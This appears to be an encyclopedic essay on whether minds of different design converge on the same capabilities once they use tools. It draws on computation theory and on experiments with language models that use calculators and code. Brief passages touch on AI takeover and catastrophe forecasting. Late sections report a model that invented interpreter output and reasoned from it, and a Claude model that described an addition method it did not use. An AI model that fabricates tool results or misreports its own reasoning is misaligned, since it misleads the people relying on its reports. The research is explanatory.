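# Tool use and general intelligence: would minds of different design converge on the same physical capabilities and solutions?

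## The claim and its terms

A human brain, a crow's brain and a large language model (a neural network trained on text) differ greatly in design, and each is bad at things that another does easily. Some people argue that these differences stop mattering much once a mind is generally intelligent, because it can use tools to make up for whatever it does badly. On this view, generally intelligent minds of very different design would be able to do much the same things and would solve physical problems in much the same ways. Critics answer that many of the most important abilities, such as persuasion, hacking, strategy and research, don't act on the physical world, and that the history of technology shows divergence as well as convergence.

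*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small language models on 16,991 multiplication problems without tools. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit problems right and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. The best of the five models got about 61% right overall. A pocket calculator would have got them all right. Larger commercial models do better, partly because they often pass big calculations to a tool. The model writes a line of code, a computer runs it, and the answer comes back as text. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which an outside program does the multiplication. The network and the program together are good at multiplying, even though the network itself has not improved.

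The argument about tools generalises from cases like this one, and it leans on several words that people use loosely.

### General intelligence and architecture

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including ones that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the mind for. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, and neither animal learns to build what the other builds. Humans have neither instinct, yet they build dams, design hives for bees, and send probes to other planets. The relevant contrast is between humans and other animals such as chimpanzees, not among humans, whose differences IQ measures.

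"General" means able to learn an unusually wide range of subjects, which is different from "human-level". People confuse the two because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence. But a human brain also contains a lot of special equipment for walking, throwing stones and outwitting other humans. A mind without any of it could do worse than a person overall and still be general.

"General" also does not mean "perfect". Suppose someone picks a long random string and runs it through a secure hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output the string, but as far as anyone knows, no mind that fits inside the physical universe could work it out from the fingerprint. Humans can still learn far more than chimpanzees can, and the term only has to pick out that difference. *Is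 Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, reports an argument that uses the term in the same way, with humans as the paradigm of general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacking it however well it calculates.

Some psychologists reject the concept. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners. The argument about tools is compatible with much of this, because it requires only a mind that is good enough at learning to acquire what it lacks, not one that is good at everything unaided.

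Whether borrowed ability should count is disputed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that compensate for a weak ability. Their examples include a model that can't store new long-term memories and relies on a huge context window (the text it can take in at once), and a model with unreliable recall that looks everything up with a search tool. They think such workarounds hide the weakness and create a brittle illusion of generality. A critic replies in *A Bad Definition of AGI* that a system could be generally intelligent and still fall short of a perfect score on their test because it relies on workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues have a point if the test is of what is inside the mind,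 but the argument about tools concerns what a mind can get done, so the workarounds count.

Architecture means the basic design of a mind, such as a human brain, a crow's brain, or a particular kind of neural network. Minds of different design tend to have different weaknesses, and even closely related ones can fail differently at the same task. When the model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, Bolton and colleagues found that the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models of similar size from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern. The difference may come from design or from training, which the study doesn't separate.

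### What a tool is

Biologists have been proposing definitions of tool use since the 1960s and have not settled on one. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) cites a comparison of the best-regarded definitions that found no criterion common to all of them. Most roughly describe an animal using an object outside its body to change another object, as when an orangutan uses a stick to pry seeds out of a stinging fruit. That description fits badly when a gorilla pokes a stick into a stream to find out how deep it is, because the gorilla learns something without changing anything. It fits notebooks and calculator programs badly for the same reason, so the argument requires a wider definition: a tool is anything outside the mind that makes a recurring kind of subproblem easier to solve.

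The idea of recurring subproblems comes from *What is a Tool?* (2024), which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth posted as johnswentworth.

1. People make plans with gaps in them. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas decides to take Interstate 5 south, turn off near Bakersfield and cross the Mojave Desert. Which exits to take and where to buy fuel can wait, because the driver expects those problems to be manageable when they come up.
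2. Similar gaps turn up in many different plans, and they form clusters. Assembling a shelf, repairing a laptop and hanging a door all reach a point where a screw has to go in or come out.
3. A tool makes one such cluster easy. A screwdriver does this for screws.

The scheme works only if the gaps are mostly independent. Where the driver buys fuel barely affects which exit to take in Bakersfield, so the driver can handle the two separately. Wentworth calls this modularity, and a good tool has to preserve it. A screwdriver must turn screws in many different places without disrupting the rest of the job, so one that shot flames out of the back would be useless inside a wooden house.

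Having one tool also changes which tools would be useful next. People who own a screwdriver make more plans that involve screws, which changes the gaps in their plans and therefore which clusters exist for the next tool to serve. Similarly, the calculator program makes it reasonable for a language model to make a plan that calls for ten thousand exact multiplications.

Wentworth also points out that people who see an unfamiliar tool in use once or twice can usually tell what it is for. He suggests this is because different people already sort subproblems in similar ways, but he leaves open whether different minds would have the same gaps in their plans.

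A commenter on *What is a Tool* doubted that gaps in a plan, meaning subproblems left for later, matter to this account. The commenter argued that someone who had never heard of screwdrivers would be unlikely to plan on dealing with a tightly fastened screw later. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the definition, which requires subproblems that recur, whether or not the planner put them off.

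A harder question is where the mind stops and the tool starts. In the same comments, the post's author is willing to extend the account to "thought-tools", proof techniques, governments and markets. The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), arguing that cognitive abilities are tools like any others and that what people call intelligence is "tools all the way down". Vinding was responding to *Tool use and intelligence*, an exchange between the researchers Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann that Baumann published. In that exchange, Gloor argues nearly the reverse, that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of the tool-shaped parts of the environment.

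If Vinding is right, "a mind makes up for its weaknesses with tools" means only that some tools make up for others. The argument still depends on separating mind from tool, because it compares what an architecture can do alone with what it can do with help. (*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, gives his terms for these as direct reach and indirect reach.) The definition above draws the line at the edge of the mind, which is a slightly arbitrary convention. A memorised method of long multiplication is part of the person's mind, while the same method written in a notebook is a tool.

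### Physical problems and non-physical capabilities

A physical problem is one where the goal is to change matter, such as by moving a stone or smelting a metal. A non-physical capability is the ability to act directly on information or other minds, such as by proving theorems, finding software flaws or persuading people.

Early predictions about AI mixed physical and mental abilities. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Many later definitions of AGI dropped the physical abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that this happened once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Hendrycks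 and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch for a different reason, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its limbs and sensors.

Many real projects involve both physical and non-physical elements. Hendrycks and colleagues list some kinds of AI that would matter strategically whether or not they were general. These include an AI that could design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and one that could run a cyber campaign against power grids or financial systems. Designing a pathogen is work with information, but someone must then physically make it. A cyber campaign works entirely on software, though it may cut off a city's electricity, so it draws on a non-physical capability even when the attacker's goal is physical.

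### Two kinds of convergence

Task convergence is the claim that different general intelligences, given tools, can perform roughly the same set of tasks. Solution convergence is the stronger claim that they would do so in similar ways. People easily confuse the two, but task convergence can hold without solution convergence.

People and a language model can reach the same sum by different methods. Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. The AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added the same numbers, and found that it ran two computations in parallel (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One roughly estimated the total and the other worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of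 carrying the 1.

An older model, GPT-J, uses a method that looks even stranger. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *A Geometric Calculator* that GPT-J represents a number as positions on circles of different sizes, much as a clock face represents the hour. To add 6 and 8, it computes the sum's position on each circle in parallel, getting 0 on the circle of size 2, 4 on the circle of size 5, and 4 on the circle of size 10. Those remainders fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24, so something else, such as a larger circle, has to settle the rough size. A person, Claude and GPT-J can all do small sums, but you couldn't tell from their answers alone how different their methods are.

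The same thing happens with physical problems. Dani and Ramsey compare hunting with a spear, a bow and a rifle. All three kill the animal, but the mechanics differ so much that one leading definition of tool use includes the spear and the bow and excludes the rifle, grouping it with nest building. Dani and Ramsey think this is a mistake. Whether the three methods count as one solution or three depends on how much detail the description includes. All of them drive something hard into an animal from a distance, but a bow and a rifle share almost no parts. Any claim that two minds would solve a problem "in the same way" therefore has to specify a level of description, because almost any two solutions look alike if described vaguely enough.

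Two minds can also show task convergence when one needs far more time, memory or money than the other to do the same job. These extra resources are called overhead.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument is as follows.

1. A general intelligence can notice its own weaknesses and get tools that cover them.
2. So, given tools, general intelligences can achieve roughly the same tasks.
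3. Physical problems have few good solutions, because everyone faces the same physics.
4. So different minds find similar solutions to physical problems.
5. The capabilities that matter are mostly physical.

Premise 2 is task convergence and rests on premise 1. Premise 4 is solution convergence for physical problems and rests on premise 3. Someone could consistently accept premises 1 and 2 but reject 3 and 4. Without premise 5, the other four could all be true and we could still infer little from them about the abilities people worry about.

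Premise 1 requires the mind to notice that it is doing badly, work out what would help, obtain it and use it properly. Noticing can be hard. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B multiplied numbers incorrectly, its answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they would usually have looked about right. In premise 2, "given tools" can mean that the tools already exist or that the mind must first make them, and these are very different conditions. Premise 3 is related to an argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* by Minsky (1985), who expected aliens to think like us partly because all problem-solvers face limits of space, time and materials.

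If the premises hold, someone forecasting AI catastrophe can use human technology as a guide both to what an AI could do and to how it would do it. They could look at what people have built, what it took and where it went wrong, and expect an AI to face much the same options and obstacles. If task convergence holds but solution convergence doesn't, they would know roughly what to fear but could be looking for the wrong warning signs. Gloor argues in the conversation with Baumann that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as society advances technologically, because tools amplify whatever edge in intelligence an AI has. Baumann thinks it depends on which tools the AI can reach, since it could plausibly use anything written down on Wikipedia but would have more trouble with unrecorded know-how or tools that require a body.

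## Universal computation and the reach of a general mind

The best theoretical support for premise 2, that general intelligences with tools can do roughly the same tasks, comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A typical rule is "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7". Machines with different tables do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting lists.

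A universal Turing machine can do the job of any other Turing machine. Its tape holds an encoded copy of the other machine's table of rules, followed by the input. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out on a stretch of tape that stands in for the other machine's tape, and repeats. Its own table stays the same whichever machine it simulates. For the same reason, a laptop can run a chess program and then a spreadsheet without new parts.

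The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute. Nobody has proved it, and it isn't obvious what a proof would look like. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that it is a claim about physics, because only the laws of physics determine which computers are possible. In his version, the laws of physics allow someone to build a computer that can simulate any physical system. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he told the podcaster Naval that aliens from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but that those computers could not compute anything ours can't.

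A person with a pencil and enough paper can act as a universal machine by looking up rules, writing symbols and moving along the paper, without understanding the program. The paper is necessary because a brain alone has too little memory. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post about AI risk, builds on this kind of universality. It argues that people can model any mathematical object, and that every system in nature is one at some level of description. According to the post, pen and paper may help when a system is too big to hold in the head, and any remaining limits are only "quantitative".

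Limits on speed and accuracy can be severe, though. Suppose a program takes 10^15 steps. A processor that does a billion steps a second finishes it in under 12 days. A person doing one step a second, without sleeping, would take about 32 million years, and would make a billion mistakes if they slipped once in every million steps.

### What the constant hides

Theorists have a precise result about how little the choice of machine matters. Let K_U(x) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes machine U print the string x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't. The invariance theorem is that for a universal machine U and any other machine V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

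K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. If we put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U will print x, and the combined program is longer than V's by the length of the interpreter. That length is c, and it's the same for every x.

Applied to minds, the theorem gives only limited support to task convergence. Whatever one mind can specify briefly, another can specify almost as briefly after a fixed amount of instruction, but that amount, c, can be any size. If the interpreter is 10 million bits long, a little over a megabyte, and V has a 1,000-bit program for x, the theorem guarantees only that U has a program of at most 10,001,000 bits, a bound too loose to be useful. The constant stops mattering only when the programs are much longer than the interpreter. Someone also has to write the interpreter, and because the theorem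 covers only the length of programs, the program it guarantees could take 10^15 steps or 10^100.

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, similarly object that universality in general ignores differences between machines in the memory, running time and code length that a program needs. These differences could have made general-purpose computers useless in practice. In their view, it is an empirical finding that one kind of chip is good enough for so many jobs, and the Church–Turing thesis only partly explains it.

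The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised an algorithm that is, in theory, close to a perfect general problem-solver. For any problem in a given class, it finds and runs a solution that takes at most five times the best provable running time, plus a constant amount of time. This constant is so large that the algorithm is impractical.

Quantum computers can efficiently simulate quantum processes, which conventional computers often simulate very slowly. But the physicist Michael Nielsen explains that they don't enlarge the class of physical processes that a computer can simulate in principle.

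### Building the machine instead of imitating it

The person with the pencil incurs the overhead at every step, so it would be far better to build a computer. Deutsch's constructor theory makes the difference exact. A constructor is anything that can cause a physical change and still be able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, roughly, a factory. Deutsch notes that when a universal computer imitates another computer, it may need more steps and more memory every time it runs the program. If the number of steps grows as the square, a million steps become a trillion. A programmable constructor can instead build the other machine first and pass all later jobs to it, so it incurs the overhead only once.

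Suppose a society with no electronics needs 200 years to build a processor that does a billion steps a second. The 10^15-step program then takes 200 years and 12 days rather than 32 million years, and the next one that size takes only 12 days. This supports premise 2 much better than the pencil does, because after the 200 years the society can do what a faster calculator can do, in about the same time per job.

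The one-off effort can still be most of the problem. Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" when it includes making the equipment and finding the resources, after the pharaoh who made Israelite slaves find their own materials for bricks. Premise 2 is far easier to defend for the ordinary version of a task, where the tools already exist.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence and thinks they all have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, though it needn't be faster at the rest. The three differ in direct reach. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person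 running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one.

Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others sets no limit on how long this would take. It could be true even if one form needed a week and another needed a thousand years. Creating a different kind of mind may be just the kind of task that the first mind is bad at. If designing a quality superintelligence depends on a few insights that can't be split into parts, a collective superintelligence could be stuck for a long time. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reports measuring significant advances per scientist and finding that they fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another replies that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries.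 Either way, adding more minds can add surprisingly little progress.

### Deutsch on people

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can equalise. He adds that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

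David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes people as "universal explainers". A review at Fourmilab says this means they can in principle explain everything, if necessary by first building the instruments and computers required. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of notes on his ideas, includes a parallel claim about physical abilities, that human bodies are factories that can turn anything into anything the laws of nature allow.

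A mind can compute something without being able to explain it. Someone who worked through an alien's thoughts with pencil and paper could carry out every step correctly without knowing what the alien was thinking about. Universality in Turing's sense covers only the steps. To account for explanation, Deutsch uses the philosopher Karl Popper's theory that new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and criticising the guesses. He infers that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. That would be a very coarse kind of solution convergence, since two minds could both guess and criticise while guessing quite different things. Turing's universality doesn't support this convergence, because any computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it, and they can work in completely different ways.

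The physical claim is on weaker ground. A universal constructor would be a machine that someone could program to perform any physically possible task. Deutsch gives an argument that one could exist:

1. Engineers could translate the instructions for anything humans can build into a program for a robot with human-like hands.
2. If some possible task were beyond that robot, the missing knowledge would presumably have to come from some non-human beings.
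3. Those beings could build a robot of their own that performs the task.
4. The two robots, with a device that sends each job to the right one, could do everything that either could do.

He presents this as a plausibility argument and conjectures that a proof exists. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still describes a proof as expected but doesn't give one.

In the 2012 paper, Deutsch also doubts that people are universal constructors. A universal constructor has to carry out any program it is given, and people might refuse. He imagines a message from space with instructions for some task, and asks what else it would have to contain to make humanity carry them out reliably and then be ready for the next message. Chipkin, in *The Universal Constructor*, reports that Deutsch has since called disobedience by far the main reason for this doubt. This hardly weakens premise 2, because refusing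 a task is different from being unable to do it.

The meaning of "possible" is a bigger problem. Deutsch calls a task possible if no law of nature forbids it, and he treats a lack of knowledge or wealth as a merely "parochial" obstacle. In 1900 no law of nature prevented doctors from making penicillin, but they didn't know about it, and their patients died of infections it would have cured. A forecast of what some mind will be able to do next year depends mostly on obstacles of this kind.

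### LeCun, Hassabis and the scrambled eye

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. His main example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because their brains are too slow and have too little memory to search through the possible moves.

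Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture can "in the Turing Machine sense" learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

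LeCun's example and the Turing-machine point are mostly about different things. The example concerns what a mind can do directly, while the Turing-machine point concerns what it could do with unlimited resources. The 747 is a better example than either for the argument about tools, but nobody could design and build one alone, so it isn't clear how much credit the individual brain deserves.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author reply that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete (able to run any program, given enough time and memory). They argue that even if brains are, limited time, memory and attention confine people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots.

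The sliver is tiny. A 10-bit input has 1,024 possible values, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, functions that give a yes or no answer to each one. Most of these functions can't be described much more briefly than by listing every answer. For 100-bit inputs, the list would have about 10^30 entries, too many for any brain or computer to store. But this limit applies to every mind that fits in the universe, so it is no reason to think that minds of different design have different reach. For premise 2, it matters whether their slivers overlap on the tasks that anyone cares about.

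Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it's no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. That is a fair point about brains, but people wrote those programs, so it's also a good example of people using a tool to get past the limits of their brains.

In an older example of LeCun's, which is harder to dismiss, architecture makes a real difference to what a mind can learn. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes him imagining that someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual cortex are largely local and neighbouring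 fibres would no longer carry neighbouring points of the image. A network without this built-in bias toward local connections would learn equally well from either order.

Even so, a device between the eye and the brain could put the signals back in order. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a program could infer from recordings which fibres belong near each other. Somebody would first have to work out what was wrong and be able to build the device.

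Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, concludes from cases like this that humans are not general intelligences. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, and lists feats that he thinks no human could learn without a computer. They include recovering a password from the sound of typing and telling from an image of someone's retina whether they smoke. He adds that a simple calculator wouldn't help. He's probably right, but people built the programs that do these things, so his list is good evidence of differences in direct reach and very little evidence about indirect reach.

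Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This seems more useful for comparing minds than whether brains are Turing-complete, because speed is one of the main things universality leaves out.

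### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 is more specific. Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores, and let f be any function that assigns a score to each candidate. A search algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and can use the scores so far to choose what to try next. After m tries it has seen a list of scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

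Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function f. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, all search algorithms do equally well on average, by any measure based on the scores they have seen.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. Alice always opens boxes 1 and 2. Bob opens box 1, then opens box 2 if he found a coin and box 3 if he didn't. Over the eight arrangements, each finds one coin on average. Bob's strategy doesn't help because the first box carries no information about the others. When box 1 contains a coin, boxes 2 and 3 each contain one in half of the four remaining arrangements.

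If coins usually came in adjacent boxes, a sensible strategy would beat a foolish one, and the real world is much more like that. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, which doesn't describe the problems that arise in a universe with particular laws of physics. Yampolskiy also quotes work by Lin and colleagues, who argue that neural networks learn well partly because the laws of physics tend to produce unusually simple patterns. For instance, distant things often have little direct effect on each other. Salamon and colleagues seem right to conclude that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularities that make them intelligible. Minds of different design can all exploit those regularities, which slightly supports premise 2.

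The theorem also doesn't account for overhead, because it counts tries and not the computing each try takes. Goldfeder and colleagues argue separately that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That counts against a mind that prepares for everything in advance, but not against one that waits for a task to come up and then builds a specialist. One of their own examples is AlphaFold, a specialist system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which the people who built it couldn't do in their heads.

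*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a mind that does well in all environments. The post raises a better worry, that generalists might be far weaker than specialists that take the same effort to build. It scores each mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get the mind's power. Suppose that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful.

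The obvious reply is to join specialists together. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) could share their abilities perfectly, they would make (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. In the post's example, however, they communicate badly and manage only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that premise 2 requires a mind to exchange information with its tools efficiently and well, which universality doesn't guarantee. Whether a mind can do this has to be tested by experiment, and language models that use calculators and other programs are now an obvious place to look.

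### Budgets and deadlines

Deutsch points out that universal computers exist only because theorists leave limits on time and memory out of the definition of a task. No architecture is the most efficient for every computation, so if "compute this within a million steps" counted as a different task from "compute this", no machine could do every task that other machines can do.

Many real tasks have deadlines. A flood forecast for next month might take 10^15 steps. The society with the processor would finish it in 12 days and have more than two weeks to move people out of the valley. The person with the pencil would need about 32 million years to get the same answer. Some forecasts may be impossible for either to make in time, since Salamon and colleagues suggest that the fastest way to predict the outcome of certain physical processes may be to let them run. Any two universal systems can compute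 the same things if they have no deadline or budget. When a task has both, the overlap in what they can compute depends on which tools each already has and how quickly it can make the rest.

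## Tools as compensation for the weaknesses of an architecture

According to premise 1, a general intelligence can notice its own weaknesses and get tools that compensate for them. Language models are a convenient test case because researchers can compare a model's performance with and without a tool.

When a language model uses a calculator program to multiply, it only reads and writes text. Developers describe the available tools in the model's input. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as a few lines of code between two markers, a separate program pauses the model until the result is ready. The model then continues from there and can make another request. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, write this system as a pair (M, O), where M is the language model and O is the external program. M writes a call, y_call, and O returns y_out = O(y_call).

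M still has to write the right call and make sense of the answer, and both take up space in its context window.

### Getting round a fixed memory

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture whose memory grows with the length of the text and whose computing needs grow with the square of that length. State space models, such as Mamba, compress the text into a memory of fixed size. They need much less computing for long texts, but they have to discard information. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tools can make up for this.

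They first proved that the limit is real. Suppose a model has 10 bits of memory, so that it can be in 1,024 different states. Adding two numbers between 0 and 999 can give 1,999 different answers. What the model writes depends only on its state when it starts to answer, so it can't reliably give more than 1,024 of them. A bigger memory only postpones the problem. In general, take a task where the number of answers needed to cover a fraction α of cases grows without limit as the problems get longer. For any fixed-memory model there is then a length n₀ such that

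error at length n ≥ 1 − α, for all n ≥ n₀

For addition this holds however small α is, so accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the thoughts have to pass through the same memory. A single call to a calculator doesn't help either, because the model would have to hold the sum, which can be any length, in memory while writing it out.

The theorem changes if the model can call a tool without limit. Malach and colleagues give the model an external memory with a pointer. The model can move the pointer left or right and read or write at its position. The memory serves as the tape of a Turing machine, so the model only has to reproduce the machine's finite table of rules. Once the training examples include nearly all the rules that matter, the model can solve problems of any length with a low error rate. The proof covers every task that a Turing machine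 can compute, but it assumes training examples that show the right procedure step by step.

In the addition experiments by Malach and colleagues, the model had two pointers, one for each number. It read a digit from each, added them and the carry, wrote down the result and moved both pointers left. Mamba, trained this way on sums of up to five digits, solved 1,000-digit sums perfectly, as did an LSTM, an older kind of fixed-memory network. When Mamba instead had a calculator that it could call only once, it was perfect on five digits but showed little or no ability to add longer numbers. When it had to predict what the memory tool would return instead of using the tool, it did badly even on five digits.

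They gave other architectures the same kind of training and tested them on harder tasks. The table shows the longest problem length at which each model got more than about 5% right, and its accuracy at that length.

| Model | Long number × two-digit number (trained on up to 10 digits) | Logic problem (trained on up to 10 nodes) | Tower of Hanoi (trained on up to 8 discs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
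| Mamba | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 98% | 12 discs, 49% |
| LSTM | 100 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 100% | 8 discs, 100% |
| Pythia (transformer) | 14 digits, 12% | 1,000 nodes, 5% | 8 discs, 100% |
| Mistral-style transformer | 20 digits, 33% | 500 nodes, 9% | 8 discs, 100% |

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, and each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A 12-disc solution takes more than 385,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and one wrong token makes it incorrect. If errors were independent, a model that made one mistake per 100,000 tokens would solve the puzzle only about 2% of the time. Mamba's 49% was also the best of ten training runs.

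In a more realistic test, models had to fix a bug that ran through many files of code. A transformer did better than Mamba on small codebases when both learned from the work of an existing coding agent. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba kept much more of its accuracy, provided it had learned to work in many small steps.

This is good evidence that a tool can cover a weakness of an architecture, though not quite for the reason the theorem gives. A 1,000-digit sum fits in about 3,300 bits, and even a small Mamba model can store far more than that. Without the tool, Mamba probably lacked a method that generalized to longer sums, rather than the space to store them.

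The results give less support to the idea that tools make architectures equal. With the same tools and training, Mamba went from 10 digits to 1,000, while Pythia barely got past 10. The Mistral-style model, which counts as a fixed-memory model under the paper's definition because it can look back only a fixed distance, also failed. Malach and colleagues conclude that an architecture can be weaker alone and stronger as part of a system. The tool changed which architecture was ahead, but a large gap remained.

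### The same model with and without tools

Lin and Xu compared two versions of the model Qwen3-8B on 512 hard competition mathematics problems. One could run Python code and the other could only write text. Each had 256 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The version with code solved 15.4% of all the problems where the text-only version failed, and the reverse happened on 1.8%.

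The version with code had also had extra training, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) helps separate the two effects because it includes a model without that training, given only a prompt inviting it to write Python. Given enough attempts, this model scored highest on four benchmarks, ahead of the same model reasoning in text.

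Much of the benefit comes from brevity. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in prose would take many millions, and Lin and Xu's models had at most 16,384 tokens per answer. So a text-only model might have the right method but too few tokens to carry it out. This is a concrete case of the overhead described in the previous section, and the tool removes nearly all of it.

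Code also helped with problems that need insight more than calculation, though it's less obvious why. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each problem could be solved by standard algorithms. On the least algorithmic problems, the version with code solved about 9% more than the version without it. In one case it worked much as a mathematician with a computer might, inferring from a simple example that the answer might be √3, testing other examples with code, and then turning to a proof.

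Stronger models can also gain a great deal from tools. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial problems whose answers a program can check. On its full set of 329 problems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet got 18.5% right without tools and 70.5% with them. Tools also changed the ranking of the models. On an easier set, where the top models cluster around 90%, tools further narrowed the differences between them, as expected under task convergence.

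The models used the tools quite differently, however. Grok 4.20 used z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, in 44% of its code calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro divided many of its calls between z3 and a similar program, pysat. The Claude models mostly wrote loops that tried one possibility after another. Llama 3.3 70B relied on a library for analysing networks. Although all of these are language models trained on a lot of the same public text, they chose different tools from the same set. This is a small piece of evidence that task convergence can occur without solution convergence.

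In theory, an optional tool can't make a model worse because the model could always ignore it, a step Lin and Xu use in their proof that tools strictly expand what a model can do. In practice, the model has to decide whether to use the tool, and learning to use it can change how the model works without it. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* found that a model trained with a code interpreter got much worse when it lost the interpreter.

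*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that had learned only from examples of reasoning with code. When no interpreter was available, it wrote a program anyway, made up the output, and reasoned from it as though it were real. It eventually got stuck in a loop, which it repeated more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. The remedy was to add examples of reasoning without code to the training.

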